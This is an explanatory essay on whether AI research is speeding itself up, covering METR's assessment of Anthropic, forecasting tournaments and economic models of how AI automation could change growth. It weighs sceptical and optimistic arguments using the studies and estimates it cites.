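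Even if Chollet's optimum exists, another kind of explosion would be possible. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A machine no cleverer than a good human researcher could still work much faster, and its owner could run many copies of it. In the equation derived from Jones's model, A can rise because the same chips run more workers, even if no worker becomes more intelligent.

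Copies are less useful if they get in each other's way. If λ is ½, a hundred times as many AI researchers would speed up progress only tenfold. Vinge would also have doubted that speed was enough, since he thought a dog that could think very fast would still never reach a human insight. But if Chollet is right that no mind can surpass people as far as people surpass dogs, fast human-level researchers could eventually discover most of what any mind could.

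### Irreducible error and the Metaculus Cup

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the nature of real tasks, rather than a lack of intelligence, limits how well AI can perform. They see few real tasks in which AI could surpass people as completely as it has in chess. Many others have high irreducible error, meaning that nobody can avoid some mistakes because the outcome is partly random, and trained people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

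A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who knows the true probability and forecasts 70 per cent has an average error of 0.21, while someone who forecasts 60 per cent has an average error of 0.22. Knowing the exact probability reduces the error by less than 5 per cent, because most of the error comes from chance.

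On 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The article notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that the cup tests forecasts over only four months.

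Comparisons with professionals have been closer. In early 2026, Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, matched a team of ten professional forecasters against the best bots on 99 questions. The professionals won by a margin that could easily have been chance. Their margin in the second quarter of 2025 was about sixteen times as large. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found the best AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports this result but compares tournament wins to exhibition matches.

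These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because people and machines would score about the same if both were close to the limit of what can be known. A large and lasting lead by machines over teams of professionals would be much stronger evidence against the prediction. Still, the bots have caught up quickly, and nobody knows where the limit is. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that the best forecasters predicted which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, so most people, at least, were far from the limit.

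AIs might also do worse on harder kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. A conditional question might ask how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

In forecasting, speed is already useful even without greater accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from the best human forecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company takes ten minutes, about a thousand times faster, and charges a few dollars. A government or a firm could use such forecasts for thousands of decisions that never justified hiring a team of forecasters.

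Irreducible error would limit what even a superhuman mind could do in politics or war, where outcomes depend on chance and on other people's choices. It is a weaker objection to recursive self-improvement, because AI researchers rarely need to predict such outcomes. They can test a new training method, measure whether it works, and repeat the test if the result is unclear. But these tests use compute and make each round of self-improvement take longer.

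## Is AI research speeding itself up now?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that AI is speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. This is not yet an intelligence explosion, because a company could work twice as fast with AI's help and still need ever more staff and chips to keep up that pace, which would mean that r is below 1 in Ord's equation. Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies, which have published only part of it.

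### How much more can researchers do with AI?

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

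Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures AI time horizons, argued that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. The estimate is lower than eightfold because code is only part of research. In one standard economic model, for example, if coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. A smaller share would mean a smaller gain. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

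Anthropic's researchers report larger gains. In March, the company asked 130 of them to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable unreleased model put the average gain at around twelve times.

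Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because one person's gain does not equal the whole company's gain. For example, suppose half of the company's research time goes on work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other half on experiments that take as long as before. The total time falls from 1 to ½ + ½ ÷ 12, or about 0.54, so research becomes only about 1.85 times as fast.

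Experiments should be more reliable than polls, but METR has had trouble running them. In early 2025, it found that software developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a later round, developers from the first study took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both results are consistent with no gain. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be the ones that AI helps most.

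Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure. Anthropic's staff, for instance, use Claude for long-postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done, which adds a lot of output but probably less value. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

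In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The index comes closer to measuring self-improvement than a count of lines of code does, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. To find out, METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data. It saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute and staff numbers, and it interviewed about fifteen people. It published its report on 5 November.

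METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Using all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

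METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration in October 2026, "perhaps ≈80%" as quoted by Noahpinion. It thought that other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

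AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

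The estimate might be too high for two reasons. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on those. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. The estimate might instead be too low if the automation of more research tasks is already speeding up progress again.

Outsiders cannot judge between these possibilities because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would for an ordinary scientific paper. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown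 calls, research group says*, although the companies give it access to their models.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company that is speeding up, so it may have had a reason to report a high figure for acceleration. But its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has already crossed, so it also had a reason to report a modest one. METR found that the public risk report Anthropic issued in August "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR (2026) had already criticised the company's February risk report for drawing conclusions about automated research from a small, poorly framed staff survey.

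### Why Naam saw no acceleration

In September, two months before METR's report, the writer Ramez Naam published "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" as a guest post on Noahpinion. He argued that there was no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up, and cited OpenAI data suggesting that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He expected diminishing returns, with each further gain in capability helping research less and requiring more compute and money.

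Naam and METR disagree partly because Naam had only public information, while METR could include models that Anthropic had finished but not released. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. The estimate was already well above 1 without the unreleased models, so they don't explain the whole disagreement.

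Another part may come from comparing one company with the whole industry. The public Epoch index, which Noahpinion describes as rising at a steady, rapid rate, covers models from many companies. If Anthropic started behind its competitors and then caught up, its rate of progress could double while the industry's best score kept rising at the usual pace. METR's warning that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow makes this a serious possibility. An equally deep investigation of OpenAI or Google would help settle this.

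The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but doubt that it will explode. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of progress now costs more than the last, and used an economic model to estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Jones's model, this corresponds to a positive β, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

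### Would progress keep speeding up by itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether it does. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI can keep speeding up its own progress while the number of human researchers, the amount of compute and other outside inputs stay the same. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

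return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each number is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so their estimate is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. The relationship between past models' compute and their scores on the Epoch index suggests an elasticity of about 6.5 for the capability gained from better algorithms.

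The remaining factor is the research gained from capability, which nobody has measured well. For the product to exceed 1, this factor must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. On the scale they use, this means that a one-point rise in the Epoch index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. The product is then about 0.6, so AI research speeds itself up, but not enough to keep accelerating without more people and chips. They add that the 9 per cent figure appears to be rising and that self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon.

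Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. Replacing ln 3 with ln 10 lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, which is below the present 9 per cent. But the threshold would rise to about 32 per cent if research effort were growing tenfold a year while efficiency only tripled. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than the calculation assumes.

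AI companies already have or could collect most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI agents.

METR's report does not contradict this calculation, whose lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR. The report ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing throughout. The clearest test would be to hold staff and compute constant and see whether progress still sped up, but no company in a race is likely to try it.

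Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the research process until another part limits further progress. This limit is similar to the bottlenecks Thorstad described. For example, if AI can improve only one of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Anyone who measured progress during a spurt would see a real acceleration and might expect it to continue.

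METR looked for limits of this kind in algorithms, compute and data, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it said it was not confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so nobody outside can check it.

An acceleration might also be confined to certain abilities. AI needs to be good at improving algorithms to speed up its own development, but not at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could improve ever faster without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter to most of the economy. METR's finding is compatible with this, because it concerns well-specified tasks.

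### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to be one of those tasks. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he says that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but, by his account, has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks this happened because a computer can check mathematical answers, so a model can practise thousands of times and learn from the results. AI research is similar because researchers can measure whether a new training method works. In both fields, he says, anyone who is persistent enough and able to connect ideas from neighbouring areas could make many discoveries.

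Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human one. AI already works at about ten times human speed and needs no nights or weekends off. A week has 168 hours, about 4.2 times a standard 40-hour working week, so those two advantages alone multiply to about 42. But the calculation covers only the researcher's own work. A training run takes just as long whether an AI or a person is waiting for the result, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

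Anthropic's tests support Patel on tasks with a fixed goal. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between a model trained by a weak supervisor and one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the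 scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks with no score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further money for experiments, and full internet access to produce a publishable paper on each question. The agents could not look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public. The researchers who had spent months on those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

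The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance, and responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Each stopped with more than half of its model credits unspent. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

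This is good evidence that, in the summer of 2026, agents with plenty of engineering skill could still lack judgement. But it comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose sceptical essay on AI as a normal technology came up earlier, were among the researchers. They acknowledged that their choices and biases could have shaped the results. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

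Early signs also suggest that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because Anthropic tested every model on the same moments.

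Anthropic argues that AI progress may not need much judgement, because most of it comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only chose directions and Claude did the rest, each person could steer far more work, which would speed up research. The size of the speedup would depend on how many good directions people can choose and whether Anthropic has enough compute to test them.

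### When might AI automate AI research?

The shortest forecasts extend recent trends. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A few months earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had thought it too early to tell whether progress was accelerating, warning that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

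These extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that, since the agents did badly at the work that remained after the engineering.

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports, though this is a company target rather than an independent forecast. A model that Kwa built in February 2026, by simplifying one from the forecasting group AI Futures, gives a later date. It predicts that AI will automate 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Kwa made the prediction before most of the 2026 evidence appeared.

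Some well-informed people have recently underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, predicted that progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's central estimate is far above Greenblatt's range, although its uncertainty range includes 1.3.

All these dates are for automating research, not for an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion's author doubts that the distinction will matter much in practice, because he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the present steady pace.

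## Why might very capable AI change the economy only gradually?

If AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, machines could become far more capable within a few years, but the economy might still change slowly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that economists' forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

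People who expect gradual change usually give one of two reasons. The first is that production needs many things that AI does not yet supply, and a shortage of any of them holds back the rest. The second is that firms take a long time to reorganise themselves around a new technology, even when it works.

### Weak links

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made some of its rubber seals, called O-rings, too brittle to work. Improving any other part of the shuttle would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer later developed a theory of production from such cases. Charles Jones, whose equation for research progress appeared earlier, uses the term "weak link" for a task that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

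His favourite example is the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

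American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Perhaps no single technology can raise growth for long. Or perhaps growth would have slowed without these inventions, in which case AI may be the next one needed to keep it at 2 per cent.

### How much past growth came from automation?

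Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned the idea of weak links into a model. An economy has to perform a fixed set of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (labour productivity × workers)

Machines and workers can replace each other completely within a task, but one task is a poor replacement for another. A farm with unlimited ploughing and no harvesting produces nothing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 between tasks, and any value below one means that every task is essential.

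A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that point the two cost the same, so switching brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Suppose a task costs $10 with either a worker or a machine, and each year workers become 0.5 per cent more productive and machines 4.1 per cent. If wages and machine prices stay the same, after twenty years the task costs about $9.05 with a worker and $4.50 with a machine.

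To find out how much this mattered, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7 per cent a year.

They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and machinery combined) up to 2023 would have disappeared. In an earlier version of the work, presented in a February talk, the two economists attributed only around half of past growth to automation, according to Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future AI*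 (2026).

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to measure the rate of automation "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If firms automated tasks at half the rate taken from ChatGPT, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. The elasticity matters less. With a value of 0.1 instead of 0.3, stopping automation in 1950 would still have removed at least 57 per cent of productivity growth.

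### What would unlimited software be worth?

Suppose that AI made one group of tasks free and unlimited. The effect is easiest to calculate when the elasticity is one half, because the model then reduces to:

1/Y = a/Y₁ + b/Y₂

In the equation 1/Y = a/Y₁ + b/Y₂, Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of two groups of tasks, and a and b are constants that reflect their importance. Let s be the first group's share of all costs. In a competitive market, a/Y₁ equals s/Y. If Y₁ becomes infinite, the a/Y₁ term disappears and the right-hand side falls to (1 − s)/Y, so total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

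Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Making half of all tasks free would double output, and making 90 per cent free would raise it tenfold. The last tasks to become free add far more output than the first, since going from 90 to 95 per cent would double output again.

For other elasticities σ, the factor is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table shows how strongly the factor depends on σ.

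| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one or more, making a single task free would make output infinite. Research that Jones and Tonetti cite puts the elasticity between machinery and labour, a related but different quantity, at 0.4 to 0.5. In his latest article, Jones estimates that replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 per cent. This matches the column for an elasticity of 0.2.

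These gains look small partly because the calculation leaves output in the other tasks unchanged. Free cognitive labour would put many people out of work, and some would take jobs in the tasks that remained. If all the labour and capital released from the automated half of the economy worked equally well in the other half, output there would double. The total gain would then be fourfold instead of twofold at an elasticity of one half, and about 2.4-fold instead of 19 per cent at 0.2. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the smaller figures may be a fair guide to the first few years and the larger ones to the economy a generation later.

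### From 3 per cent growth to 13 per cent

Jones and Tonetti also simulated how automation might spread, since AI will not make half of all tasks free at once. In their simulations, research produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve workers. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. This feedback speeds up automation, but the tasks people still do slow it down.

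Jones presented updated results in May 2026. In the slow case, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have since the 1950s. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.3 per cent in 2040, 2.6 per cent in 2060 and 3 per cent in 2080. By 2080, people are 38 per cent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent, and about four and a half times as rich as in 2020. The slow case would therefore still bring much of the plenty that Keynes had in mind.

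In the fast case, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", machines in every industry improve as quickly as computers have. Annual growth starts at 4.7 per cent and reaches 7.3 per cent after ten years and 13 per cent after twenty, a rate at which the economy doubles in less than six years. The simulation starts in 2020, and the American economy has not grown nearly this fast since then, so the dates are already wrong. The intervals between them could still indicate how long such a change would take once it began.

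Jones and Tonetti describe the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ, which is similar to r in Ord's equation because growth explodes if it is above 1. Φ is approximately:

Φ ≈ [labour improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ economic growth

All rates are percentages per year, and the automation rate is how fast people's share of tasks is shrinking. In the March version, the slow case gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1. The fast case, with an automation rate of 4 per cent, gives about 2.

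The slow case is just below the threshold. An automation rate of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7 would push the approximate value above 1. Even below the threshold, growth in the March model climbs towards 19 per cent a year, although it would take far more than a century to get there. The model is better evidence that an acceleration would start slowly than that an explosion will never happen.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes, but if people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year. In the slow case, the two futures look almost identical for the next 75 years.

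The estimates have also changed between versions. Jones's slides from February projected baseline income in 2080 at 55 per cent above the old trend, not 38 per cent. Revisions of that size do not change the general picture of a slow start.

Other economists expect even less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1 per cent higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 per cent higher on theirs.

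### Could AI remove the bottlenecks sooner?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. The model has one general stock of ideas that improves every kind of machine, but in practice companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding output back, because that would be most profitable. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Ideas can only produce more ideas by first making the whole economy richer.

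Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, a third way of doing a task alongside machines and people. Companies could add more digital workers by investing, while the human workforce grows slowly. He also doubts that the model's parameters would stay the same, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make new ideas easier to reach.

He admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model with them. The historical data may also partly reflect his point about aiming research at bottlenecks already. Firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate those first. Progress was still slow, perhaps because some tasks stay expensive when they are hard to automate. AI would need to be better than earlier research at automating those tasks, not just better funded.

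Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fast case. At that rate, the economy would double in under three years. McCluskey thinks nearly all of the disagreement is about robots. He expects them to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. In his view, their software can now learn and mainly needs more data and compute, and the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

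If McCluskey is right, the elasticity hardly matters. A low elasticity slows growth in the model because people do the remaining tasks, and people improve slowly. Once robots can do those tasks, the weak links would be things like energy, whose supply grows faster than the number of skilled electricians. He adds that Jones and Tonetti's sources end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

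That last criticism is fair, but his own evidence is thin on physical work, where it matters most. He relies on METR's time horizons and other tests of mental work, and asserts without evidence that the trend will extend to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may do for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night and rewiring a renovated building. Success at computer tasks is little evidence that AI can do either. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than twenty years after the 2005 robot race that made them seem close.

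Not all economists agree with Jones and Tonetti about how quickly AI would change the economy. The two list several works that raise the possibility of explosive growth if AI automates both production and research, including Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). The disagreement is mostly about how soon AI would automate the last important tasks.

Weak links slow AI's benefits more than its harms. Jones warns that a criminal who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system's software, can damage everything that depends on it. AI could therefore cause sudden harm even while incomes rise gradually.

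### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, though their reason has more to do with how organisations adopt technology than with how tasks fit together. They compare AI to the industrial revolution, but call it a "normal" technology because they expect it to spread as electricity did, with a long delay between invention and full effect. In slides about their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that the transformation will come "over decades".

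Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 speech to AI researchers in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He divides the process into four stages that move at different speeds. First, researchers improve the models, which is happening quickly. Companies then build products from them, such as coding agents. Next, early users learn what these products are good for. Finally, whole industries reorganise around them, which he thinks takes decades and has barely begun, even in software.

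Electric factories show why the last stage is slow. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. When owners replaced it with an electric engine but changed nothing else, they gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building around the order of the work, which also required new training and new ways of hiring. The whole change took about forty years. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called it "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

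AI might spread faster than electricity did, because a firm can subscribe to it without buying motors or rebuilding a factory. It could also help managers plan how to reorganise work around it. But many of the obstacles Narayanan lists are outside the technology. Hospitals and law firms have to make unwritten knowledge available to the models, and legislators have to change rules that forbid some uses, often for good reasons. New medicines need clinical trials that can take ten to fifteen years. This delay matters especially for plenty because, as Conversable Economist suggests, better health may be a greater benefit of AI than economic growth.

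Unreliable agents are another obstacle. Two agents can both score 70 per cent on a standard test even if one always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks and the other fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task. A firm could give the first agent the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately in models released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

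### What would change Narayanan's mind?

Narayanan says that his framework is correct "unless and until" something makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He adds that the term covers very different achievements. It could mean that a company lets an AI try thousands of small changes to its own design and keep the ones that work, which software has done for years. It could also mean that AI replaces the creativity of all the hundreds of thousands of people around the world who improve it. He would count only something like the second as a break from the past.

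Even then, Narayanan expects the delays outside the laboratory to remain. An earlier guide in AI as Normal Technology went further and applied the whole argument to self-improving AI, on the grounds that benefits and risks come from using a system, not from building it. Narayanan concedes more in the July speech, but he does not say what evidence would count as a break from gradual change, such as firms reorganising in two years instead of twenty.

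The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that diffusion is slow and that tests exaggerate how useful AI is, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. Their evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. A system that could learn a job as a new employee does would need less reorganisation, because firms are already organised around employees. Narayanan replies that electric motors also looked like drop-in replacements at first. But a motor could not ask what to do next, so the comparison becomes weaker as agents become more capable and reliable.

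### What are firms doing with AI?

Use of AI is growing steadily, but most American firms still say they don't use it. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, with the survey question unchanged, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that rate, about six points a year, every firm would use AI in about thirteen years. New technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, though, and the survey counts a firm that drafts its emails with AI the same as one that has reorganised around it.

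Software is a better place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

Weak links can explain a gap of this size. Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that works, and he estimates that writing the code was about a third of the job. If AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the whole job takes ⅔ + ⅓ ÷ 2.8, or about 79 per cent of the previous time. Output then rises by 27 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in the study. The match may be partly luck, since more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding.

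Radiology is a similar case. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. He has since withdrawn the prediction. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and when scans get cheaper, doctors order more of them.

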